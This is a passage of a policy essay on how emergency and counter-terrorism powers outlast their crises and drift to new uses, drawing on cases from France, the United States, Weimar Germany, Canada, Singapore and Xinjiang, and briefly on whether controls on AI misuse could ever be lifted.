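On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. That night President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. Officials could now order home searches without a judge's permission, confine people to a town and make them report to the police, close meeting places, and ban demonstrations.

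The cabinet could maintain the state of emergency for only 12 days without a new Act of parliament. The National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend it for three months. In the same Act, parliament removed the government's power under the 1955 law to control the press during an emergency.

On the morning of 14 July 2016, Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end on 26 July, after eight months. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency by another six months. The state of emergency had been in force throughout and had not stopped the attack. Hollande's reversal illustrates how hard it is for a leader to give up a power when people are afraid. But the danger was real, so he was not necessarily wrong to change course.

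Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017. By then police had carried out more than 4,000 searches and officials had confined over 400 people, many of them Muslims and some with no connection to terrorism. Before the Paris climate conference in late 2015, the government put at least 24 environmental activists under house arrest because it expected disorder and said the police were too busy with terrorism to manage protests as well. Amnesty International counted 639 orders in the first 18 months that kept particular people away from protests, and most of these orders concerned protests over a change to labour law.

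A law of October 2017 then moved several of the powers into ordinary law in a weaker form. A judge had to approve searches of homes. Officials could still confine someone, but only to an area at least as large as a municipality and for no more than 12 months in total. They could use these powers only to prevent terrorism, so the law gave them no basis for confining climate activists. Parliament set the main measures to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them by seven months and made them permanent in July 2021.

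### The United States since 1979

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had four outdated national emergencies in force. As Becky Little recounts in an article for History, Franklin Roosevelt had declared one during the bank failures of 1933, Harry Truman another, and Richard Nixon the other two. About 470 provisions of federal law gave presidents extra powers in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that depended on the old emergencies and set rules for new ones.

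Under the Act, the president must name the laws that an emergency activates. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice to continue it (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026). This automatic expiry should work against the ratchet, but the president can prevent it with just a short notice.

Congress had also given itself the power to end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, so Congress now needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* finds that Congress has effectively ended only one emergency, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. When both houses voted in 2019 to end Donald Trump's emergency at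 the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution.

The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's assets while Iranian militants held American embassy staff hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends it to November 2027 because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized".

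The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between 1979 and 24 June 2026. At least 47 were still in force on that date. Of these, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. The status of several others is unclear because no president formally ended or renewed them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) announced another in August 2026, to protect the electricity grid, so about 48 were in force in late 2026.

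Most of these emergencies are less alarming than the figures suggest. Of the 24 that are over ten years old, 22 involve a 1977 law that lets presidents freeze property and block trade, and most are used to sanction foreign governments, armed groups or officials. Presidents have also let at least 34 emergencies end, although in several cases they declared a similar one soon afterwards. Elizabeth Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) points out that many countries' constitutions allow a head of state to suspend rights in an emergency. In the United States, most of the president's emergency powers come from Congress, which in principle can take them back.

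On 14 September 2001, three days after the 9/11 attacks, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency that let him call reservists to active duty and expand the armed forces. In September 2026 Trump renewed it for the 25th year in a row, explaining that "the terrorist threat continues" (Sharon Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). This is true, but it will probably remain true for as long as there are terrorists, so it doesn't indicate what would count as the end of the emergency.

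Long use has made it easy for presidents to declare new emergencies. Bush declared 14 in eight years and Barack Obama 12, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, while Trump had declared at least 12 in the first 20 months of his second term. In 2025 he became the first president to use the sanctions law to tax imports from almost every country. The Supreme Court ended this in February 2026, ruling that the law did not allow it. Justice Robert Jackson had warned that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies" in 1952, when the Court stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills (quoted in Ben Diamond, *One Emergency After Another*, 2026).

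### Three outcomes

The table compares how long each power was supposed to last with how long it actually lasted. For the United States, it uses the emergency of September 2001.

| Power | Deaths in the triggering event | First time limit | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstag Fire Decree | None | None | 12 years |
| British Prevention of Terrorism Acts | 21 | Six months | 26 years, then a permanent law |
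| Egypt's state of emergency | About 11 | One year | Almost 31 years |
| France's state of emergency | 130 | 12 days | Two years, then partly a permanent law |
| US emergency after 11 September | Nearly 3,000 | One year | 25 years so far |

Every one of these governments that set a time limit kept renewing the power long after the first limit had passed. The cases are well known partly because the powers lasted, so they are not evidence of how often emergency powers outlast the emergency. They do show that a time limit is a weak safeguard if the people who benefit from the power decide whether to renew it. Death tolls hardly explain why some emergencies lasted longer than others. France's followed far more deaths than Egypt's and lasted a fifteenth as long. A better explanation is that French ministers had to defend a new bill in parliament every few months, whereas Mubarak controlled his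 parliament and an American president only has to publish a notice to renew an emergency.

An emergency power can outlast its emergency in three different ways.

In Egypt and the United States, the powers stayed in force as emergency powers. How much harm this does depends on what the power allows. American sanctions on Belarus have lasted since 2006 without threatening American democracy, while Egypt's detention law helped keep a president in office. A power extended this way still has a deadline, which gives a legislature that wants to end it an occasion to do so.

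Britain and France moved emergency powers into ordinary law. Britain's permanent law covered more kinds of terrorism than the temporary Acts, but it required a judge, rather than a minister, to decide whether suspects could be held beyond 48 hours. It also left out the power to bar people from Great Britain, which ministers had already let lapse. France also gave judges a larger role and narrowed the purpose for which the powers could be used. So making a power permanent can also make it less dangerous. But it ends the regular votes on renewal, so nobody now has to persuade the French parliament that confining people without a trial is still necessary.

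This outcome bears most directly on AI, because measures such as customer checks would usually be ordinary law from the start. They would not be tied to a declared emergency, and unless the legislature added a sunset clause, nobody would have to defend them by a set date.

Germany is the only one of the five cases in which the government used the emergency power to destroy the constitution. The decree is the most famous example of the danger, and people often cite it against far milder measures. But it had that effect because of several other conditions, most of which are missing in the other four.

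### What Hitler had besides the decree

Germans had grown used to government by decree before Hitler took office. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures and suspend basic rights, and the Reichstag could cancel these measures by majority vote. When it tried to do so in July 1930, Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the decree again. After that, the parliamentary check hardly worked. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and only five in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to 66. Jackson, who had been the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, noted in his 1952 opinion that German governments had suspended rights more than 250 times in 13 years.

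Earlier leaders had sometimes used Article 48 to save the republic. In 1923 President Friedrich Ebert relied on it during hyperinflation, communist unrest and Hitler's failed coup in Munich, and he later let the measures lapse. This supports the view that a democracy needs emergency powers. It also shows how much depended on the president's character, since the article's text was the same in 1933.

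Hitler's party also controlled most of the police. Prussia, by far the largest German state, had a Social Democratic government until July 1932, when Chancellor Franz von Papen removed it by emergency decree and took over the state's police. Göring gained control of them when Hitler became chancellor. On 22 February 1933, five days before the fire, he began to enrol about 50,000 men as auxiliary police, most of them from Nazi paramilitary groups. When Hindenburg signed the decree, the government already had the men to enforce it and faced no independent force that might refuse. The army did not intervene. In March the Nazis used the decree to take over the states they did not yet control.

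Despite the arrests, the Nazis won only 43.9 per cent of the vote on 5 March and needed a nationalist party to form a majority. To make laws without parliament or president, Hitler needed an Enabling Act, which required two thirds of the votes. It passed on 23 March by 444 to 94, with armed Nazi paramilitaries in the building. The police had arrested or driven into hiding all 81 Communist deputies, and 26 Social Democrats were also missing. If the missing deputies had all voted no, the Act would still have passed with 69 per cent. If the 73 deputies of the Catholic Centre Party had also voted no, it would have failed with about 58 per cent. The Centre deputies voted for it, some out of fear and some because Hitler had promised to respect the rights of the Church.

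## How often emergency powers damage democracy, and when they are withdrawn

Few states of emergency lead to dictatorship, as Germany's did in 1933. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024). Governments declare them after floods and earthquakes as well as bombings and coups. To estimate the usual damage, researchers have to compare many emergencies, including little-known ones.

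### Democracies under a state of emergency

Democracies are 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than at other times. Lührmann and Rooney (2020) calculated this figure in *Autocratization by Decree* from data on 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, adjusting for other influences such as economic development and inequality. They measured democracy with ratings from the V-Dem Institute, which relies on more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings show 54 episodes in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down (Lührmann and Rooney, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019).

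The 75 per cent increase is from a low starting risk. If 54 declines are spread over 60 democracies and 43 years, a democracy has roughly a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, and an emergency would raise that to between 3 and 4 per cent. The true rates are somewhat higher, because many of these countries became democracies only partway through the period, but most democracies still get through a year of emergency without a decline. The estimate also depends on how the researchers did the analysis. The first edition of *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) put the increase at 59 per cent for the same number of democracies and the same years.

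The outlook is much worse once a decline has begun. When a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86 per cent of cases.

### Intent or effect

A leader who already intends to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency. Democracy will then decline during the emergency even if the leader would have done the same damage without it, so the correlation between emergencies and democratic decline may reflect leaders' intentions rather than the effect of emergency powers.

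Turkey shows how hard it is to separate the effects of an emergency from what a leader would have done anyway. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and detained thousands of people without trial. In 2017, while the emergency was still in force, he won a referendum that gave the president more power. Erdoğan had been putting pressure on judges and journalists for years before the coup, so he would probably have done some of this anyway, but emergency decrees let him do it faster and without parliament. A statistical study counts all of this as one emergency and one decline in democracy, so it can't show how much of the decline the emergency caused.

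In their first edition, Lührmann and Rooney write that emergencies may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also speed up its decay. Adjusting for wealth and inequality doesn't solve this problem, because neither measures what a leader intends.

Natural disasters provide a better test because leaders can't cause them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared types of emergency in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democracy declined after governments declared emergencies over domestic man-made events, but not after they declared them over natural disasters. Declaring an emergency therefore doesn't seem to damage an established democracy by itself. This doesn't prove that emergency powers are harmless, because governments responding to a flood have little use for some of the powers they use after a riot, such as bans on demonstrations.

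Bjørnskov and Voigt analyse natural disasters separately, because terrorism and unrest are partly reactions to what a government does. In a 2022 article they found that, among disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. They suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves. But countries with powerful executives may also have worse hospitals and building codes, so the finding is suggestive at best.

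They mainly compare constitutions, scoring how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so, such as the power to suspend rights or censor the press. This partly avoids the problem of intent, because the rules usually predate the leader who uses them. But a country with a history of strongmen may have both a permissive constitution and a leader inclined to abuse it.

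*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) applies this approach to 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and, separately, to the member states of the main organisation of Islamic countries. More terrorist incidents made an emergency more likely, but governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike them. Repression generally rose substantially after a declaration. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. This may mean that emergencies don't prevent attacks, or that governments keep them in force where they expect more violence.

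Ordinary counter-terrorism laws look less harmful in this kind of comparison. In 82 countries between 1970 and 2014, civil liberties fell after terrorist attacks, but passing a new law had no reliable effect on them. Researchers could count the new laws but not measure how strict they were, so this is weak evidence that any particular law is safe. It does suggest that what police and ministers do straight after an attack affects civil liberties more than the number of laws parliament passes.

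*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, also puts less weight on emergency powers. It tentatively concludes that terrorism is most likely to harm democracy by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics. If so, counting declared emergencies misses much of the danger, because security agencies can expand without a declaration.

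### The pandemic

COVID-19 reached almost every country regardless of what its leaders wanted, and it gave all those governments a reason to claim new powers at about the same time. In early May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency.

*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) describes how V-Dem tracked seven types of violation by 144 governments during the pandemic, including discrimination, police brutality, limits on parliament and measures without an end date. A lockdown counted as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. Coders scored the severity of each type and combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1.

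Only 13 governments committed no violations between March 2020 and June 2021, according to Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021). Their figures imply that 35 of the 69 democracies in the data committed moderate or major violations in at least one quarter. "Moderate" starts at 0.20 on the index, the score of Belgium and the United States, so a country can reach that level without being close to a dictatorship. The index probably exaggerates the effect of the pandemic, because coders could not always separate new restrictions on the press from old ones.

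Between the second quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2021, the number of countries with no violations doubled from 17 to 34, and the number with major violations fell from 37 to 19. But 110 countries still had at least minor violations in mid-2021, and the number with major violations had stopped falling. In December 2020, 43 countries had emergency measures with no time limit.

Elections recovered too. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. Most postponements came in the first few months.

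Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between violations and reported deaths from COVID-19. Governments that abused their powers therefore gained no obvious public health benefit, although autocracies may have hidden more deaths.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations (13 per cent) unlawful because governments broke the constitution's rules for declaring, using or ending them. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were instead substantially more likely in democracies, and that a better rule of law went with a higher risk. The risk was also higher where the constitution's emergency provisions were more permissive, which suggests that democracies didn't break more rules simply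 because theirs were stricter. Good institutions evidently didn't stop governments from acting unlawfully when most people were frightened.

Courts sometimes corrected abuses of emergency powers quickly. Lesotho's prime minister suspended parliament in March 2020, and the High Court ruled this illegal in April. Malawi's courts blocked a lockdown that had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, however, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against him over arbitrary detentions, and in May 2021 his allies in the legislature removed the judges.

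Some governments replaced one emergency with another. In May 2022, as Hungary's pandemic emergency was about to end, Viktor Orbán's government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine. Britain, by contrast, let most of the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act expire after two years, in March 2022.

### The argument against the ratchet

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, reject the ratchet effect in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that the executive gains power when danger rises, because only it can act quickly enough, and loses that power when the danger recedes. If every crisis had permanently reduced Americans' freedom, they would have had very little left after a civil war, two world wars and the Cold War. Instead, they had more civil liberties at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

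They also question why a legislature could not repeal a law that nobody needs anymore. If it keeps the law, the crisis may have taught people something useful, and the earlier rules were not necessarily the right ones.

This is a good reply to the claim that emergency powers always accumulate. It is less convincing about how powers persist, because ministers who fear blame for the next attack have a reason to keep even a useless power. The growth of American liberty isn't conclusive either, because campaigns such as the civil rights movement could have expanded freedom while wars were reducing it. Three cases in which a government gave up a power or a court condemned it show how such powers are corrected and how long that takes.

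#### Loyalty measures in the early Cold War

In March 1947 President Harry Truman ordered loyalty investigations of all federal employees. Boards could dismiss people on the word of informants whom the accused never got to question. By 1956 the government had dismissed about 2,700 employees, and some 12,000 had resigned. Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, came from the other party but made dismissal easier. His 1953 order extended the grounds to personal conduct, including homosexuality.

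The anti-communist campaign in the United States lost support after the Korean War ended in 1953. In the spring of 1954 millions of people watched televised hearings in which Senator Joseph McCarthy bullied army witnesses, and in December the Senate condemned him by 67 votes to 22. In June 1956 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could summarily dismiss employees only if their jobs affected national security. John Marshall Harlan, who wrote the opinion, had joined the Court the year before.

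The Soviet Union was still a dangerous enemy, so the correction did not depend on the foreign threat ending. But it was slow and incomplete. A 1950 law that allowed mass detention of suspected subversives in an emergency stayed in force until 1971, although no president used it. The attorney general's list of subversive organisations lasted until 1974. In 1956 the FBI began a secret programme to disrupt the Communist Party. A Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, exposed the programme in detail two decades later.

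#### The internment of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that let the army remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Roughly two thirds were American citizens. By the spring of 1944 senior officials had told Roosevelt that there was no longer a military reason to keep them out, but he waited until after the November election to end the exclusion.

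On 18 December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave his home. The same day, it ruled that the government could not detain a citizen it accepted was loyal. The army had announced the end of the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast a day earlier, and people began to return in January 1945.

An official apology took much longer. In the early 1980s researchers found documents showing that government lawyers had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court, and a judge overturned Korematsu's conviction. A federal commission blamed the internment on racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. In 1988, after years of campaigning by Japanese Americans, Congress apologised and granted each survivor 20,000 dollars, though many of those interned had died by then.

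#### Canada's Emergencies Act

In early 2022 protesters against COVID-19 rules blocked central Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February Justin Trudeau's government used the Emergencies Act for the first time. It banned certain protests and required banks to freeze, without a warrant, the assets of people involved. The police cleared Ottawa within a week, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

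The Act requires an inquiry after every use, and in early 2023 the inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal test (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026). A Federal Court judge disagreed in January 2024. Two years later, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in *2026 FCA 6* (2026). It found that the government had no reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency or that existing laws were inadequate, and that its measures had violated free expression and the protection against unreasonable searches.

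The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reported in October that the Canadian government accuses the courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". The Supreme Court agreed that month to hear the government's appeal, so it could still overturn the rulings. The rulings are unusual because judges in common-law countries have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies, as Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes.

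| Measure | Time until the main power ended or narrowed | Time until later correction | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US loyalty programme, 1947 | 9 years | 27 years, when the government abolished its list of subversive organisations | Televised hearings, the end of the Korean War, new judges |
| Internment, 1942 | Nearly 3 years | 46 years, for the apology and payments | Receding danger and a court case, then archives and campaigning |
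| Canada's emergency, 2022 | 9 days | 23 months for the first ruling and 47 for the second, with an appeal pending | The end of the protests, then lawsuits by civil liberties groups |

Posner and Vermeule are right that these powers receded. But in two of the three cases the correction came too late for most of the people harmed, and all three happened in countries that kept holding free elections. So their argument offers little reassurance about a power that makes elections less free.

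### What makes governments give powers back

Most emergencies end. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, examined 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries returned very quickly to their earlier level of civil liberties. Others took a long time, and some may never return to it in practice. The return was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency.

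Independent courts help, but they tend to act late. Canada's judges ruled long after the emergency, and the American Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans during the war. A late ruling can still make the next government more cautious. Peltz found that abuse was less likely in democracies with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency provisions. But courts can protect the public only if rulers obey them, and Bukele had judges replaced.

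A change of government does less to curb such powers directly than one might expect, because new leaders inherit the powers along with the problems. Eisenhower widened Truman's loyalty programme, and Mark Carney's government has continued to defend Trudeau's use of the Emergencies Act, although both men belong to the same party. The possibility of losing office probably restrains a government more than an actual change does, because ministers who expect to be in opposition one day have a reason to limit what their successors can do.

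Publicity played a large part in both American cases. Television turned many viewers against McCarthy, and documents from the archives reopened Korematsu's case. People could not campaign against the FBI's secret programme until they knew about it. Secrecy is a serious obstacle to opposing surveillance, because people whose messages an agency reads usually don't know it, unlike people who lose a job or spend years in a camp.

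When a threat visibly ends, a government loses its easiest excuse for keeping emergency powers. The protesters' trucks left Ottawa, and Japan was clearly losing the war by late 1944. But a government can still keep its powers if nobody can make it give them up. El Salvador declared a state of emergency in March 2022, after gangs murdered 87 people in three days. The official murder rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 2 in 2024, yet the legislature kept renewing the emergency every month. In 2025 the legislature also abolished the limit on presidential terms.

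### Whether a threat from AI would visibly end

Unlike a war or a riot, AI misuse as a whole is unlikely ever to have a visible end. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and each new generation of models could bring new dangers. A year without an attack might mean that the controls were working or that nobody had tried. An official who wanted to keep the controls could therefore cite either an attack or the absence of one to justify them.

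Particular dangers could end, though. If AI lets criminals exploit a flaw in hospital software, that danger ends once the hospitals fix the flaw. A power that a legislature creates to address one such danger can have a natural stopping point, unlike a power to prevent "AI misuse".

The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that an emergency can end while the danger continues. When the World Health Organization declared the global emergency over in May 2023, the virus was still killing people, but societies were prepared to live with it. Governments could also decide to tolerate some level of risk from AI, but they would find it much harder to agree that they had reached it. Health officials could track the virus through weekly counts of deaths and hospital admissions, whereas nobody can count the pandemics that terrorists might have started with AI.

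## How counter-terrorism surveillance came to be used for other purposes

Surveillance powers and data can come to be used for purposes other than the one that justified them. In this process, called function creep, the institution itself adopts the new use, often legally. This differs from abuse by one official, such as a police officer looking up a former girlfriend's address. Function creep can be hard to notice when the original purpose is vague, because almost any new use can seem to fit a law that allows surveillance for "national security."

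Tom Charles Huston, an aide to President Richard Nixon who drafted a plan for more domestic spying in 1970, later told a Senate committee that officials shift their surveillance from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

### The FBI and COINTELPRO

In 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, a secret programme against the Communist Party, which took Soviet money and had helped Soviet spies. By 1968 the FBI was also using the programme against the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black political organisations and students who opposed the Vietnam War. Klansmen had murdered civil rights workers, so some of the new uses were popular and may have saved lives. But agents used the same methods on peaceful people. They wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, persuaded employers to fire people and spread false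 rumours that activists were informers.

The FBI began tapping Martin Luther King's phones in 1963, on the grounds that one of his advisers had communist ties. In November 1964 it mailed him a tape of recordings from his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

The public learned of the FBI's COINTELPRO programme after eight opponents of the Vietnam War burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent the files they stole to newspapers. The FBI ended the programme the following month. The Church Committee, the Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976, counted 2,370 COINTELPRO actions over 15 years, more than half of them against the Communist Party. It also found that FBI headquarters held over 500,000 domestic intelligence files. Agents had watched the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People for 25 years in search of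 communist infiltration, although an early report had found that the organisation tended to avoid communists.

Congress set up permanent intelligence committees after the inquiry. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required the government to get a special court's approval for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

### American phone records

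After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush bypassed that court. According to *Statement of David Medine* (2014), testimony by the chairman of a federal privacy board, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. The surveillance court approved the programme in May 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the main counter-terrorism law passed after the attacks.

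Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records that were relevant to an investigation. The government argued that nearly everyone's phone records were relevant because terrorists' calls would be among them. Each day, phone companies therefore handed over the date, length and phone numbers of almost every call, but not what people said. An analyst with good reason to link a number to terrorism could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one suspect's number would lead to about a million others.

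The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published the first of Edward Snowden's documents. Officials said that the NSA's surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities, but that figure covered several programmes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) used classified files and briefings to assess the phone records separately. The board found no threat to the United States for which the records had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation", and no attack that they had helped to discover or stop. In one case they arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a man who had sent money to a Somali armed group and was not planning an attack.

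The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, though two of its five members disagreed with parts of its analysis. But it saw no sign of bad faith, and Medine testified that none of the violations reported to the court involved significant intentional misuse. The function creep was therefore mainly in how officials interpreted the law. They stretched a power to obtain particular records until it covered nearly everybody's, but kept using the records mainly to look for terrorists.

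Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies, where the NSA could search them with a court's approval. That system cost about 100 million dollars over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

### Section 702

The government makes a much better case for Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies obtain the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. In July 2014, a second report by the oversight board found that this surveillance had helped to uncover and stop specific terrorist plots. The government says that over 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*), though that figure doesn't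 measure how many attacks it prevents.

Agencies had about 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, and any American who writes to one of them can end up in the database. FBI agents may then search it for Americans without a warrant. In April 2022 the surveillance court reviewed searches that broke even the existing rules, up to 278,000 of them according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. They covered people involved in the 2020 George Floyd protests, suspected participants in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In some cases analysts had no clear idea what they were looking for.

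These searches affected people on the left and the right, which suggests carelessness more than a political plan. They were also far less harmful than what the FBI did to King. But the FBI searched for 19,000 political donors by mistake, and it could use the same access to run such searches deliberately.

Congress tightened the rules in 2024. FBI agents now have to record a reason for each search and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it. The FBI's own count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *FISA Section 702* (2026), by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, argues that these counts are incomplete. In August 2024 Justice Department officials discovered that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let agents run searches of the data without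 logging them. The department said it had switched the tool off by early 2025, but the surveillance court reportedly found in March 2026 that the FBI was using a similar one. If so, the true size of the fall is unknown.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, a rare case in which a sunset clause took effect. Surveillance continued because existing court orders remain valid until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court reportedly issued a one-year approval in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, they will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

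Distrust of the people who would use the surveillance power helped block its renewal. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. By November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were again pushing for renewal. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Congress, more sympathetic to privacy reforms, takes office. As of early December, Congress had still not renewed the power.

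Two Republican committee chairmen have suggested that the administration draft an executive order in case it needs one to fill the gap. Under such an order, the president would authorise surveillance that Congress had not, as happened in 2001.

### COVID-19 data and the police

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing system, in March 2020. Phones and small tokens used Bluetooth to record which users had been nearby, so health officials could warn people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised the data would be used only for contact tracing. By the end of the year more than 70 per cent of residents had joined, and the government planned to require the system for entry to many public places.

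On 4 January 2021 another minister admitted, in answer to a question in parliament, that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. Balakrishnan said that when he made his promise, he had not thought of the criminal procedure code, which lets police demand almost any data. Because this older law already covered the data, nobody had to decide to extend the system to criminal investigations.

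Within a month, Parliament limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, but it did not restore the original promise. In 2023 the government closed the system and deleted all the data except those connected with the murder case.

Germany's experience suggests that technical limits are more reliable than legal ones. Its official contact-tracing app kept records of encounters on people's phones, so there was no central store for the police to request. Luca, a private app that many restaurants used to register customers, let health offices retrieve guest lists. In late 2021, police in Mainz used it to find 21 possible witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant. The law allowed only health officials to use the data, and prosecutors apologised.

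A more political misuse occurred in China's Henan province in 2022. China's health codes showed green, yellow or red on a person's phone, and a red code could confine that person to quarantine. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest about frozen savings. The depositors noticed at once because they could see the colour change on their phones. The city of Zhengzhou later admitted that 1,317 depositors' codes had been turned red, and it punished five officials.

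### The attacks before the campaign in Xinjiang

China's treatment of the Uyghurs is the most extreme of these cases, and it began as a response to real terrorism. Nearly 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, live in Xinjiang in north-west China. In July 2009, riots in the regional capital, Ürümqi, killed 197 people by the official count, most of them Han Chinese.

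Attacks then spread beyond the region. In October 2013 three Uyghurs drove a car into a crowd near Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing themselves and two tourists. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, more than 2,000 kilometres from Ürümqi. In April a bombing at Ürümqi's railway station killed one bystander, and on 22 May attackers drove into a street market in the city and threw explosives, killing 39. In July, according to the government, attackers killed 37 civilians in Yarkand county and police shot dead 59 attackers. Uyghur groups abroad say that police killed many more people there, most of them protesters. The official figures total 110 victims in nine months.

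The day after the market bombing, the government announced a year-long "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism", which continued after the year ended. Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet, became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, and officials began detaining people on a huge scale in the spring of 2017. By the government's own account, the last terrorist attack in Xinjiang took place in December 2016. The earlier years of the campaign may have helped to stop the attacks, but the mass detentions began too late to have done so.

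### How the police chose whom to detain

Police in Xinjiang use a computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that the system combines biometric, medical, electricity, location and phone data with a database of second-hand cars. Cameras also feed into it, some with software designed to recognise Uyghur faces. The system flags people as suspicious and sends their names to the police.

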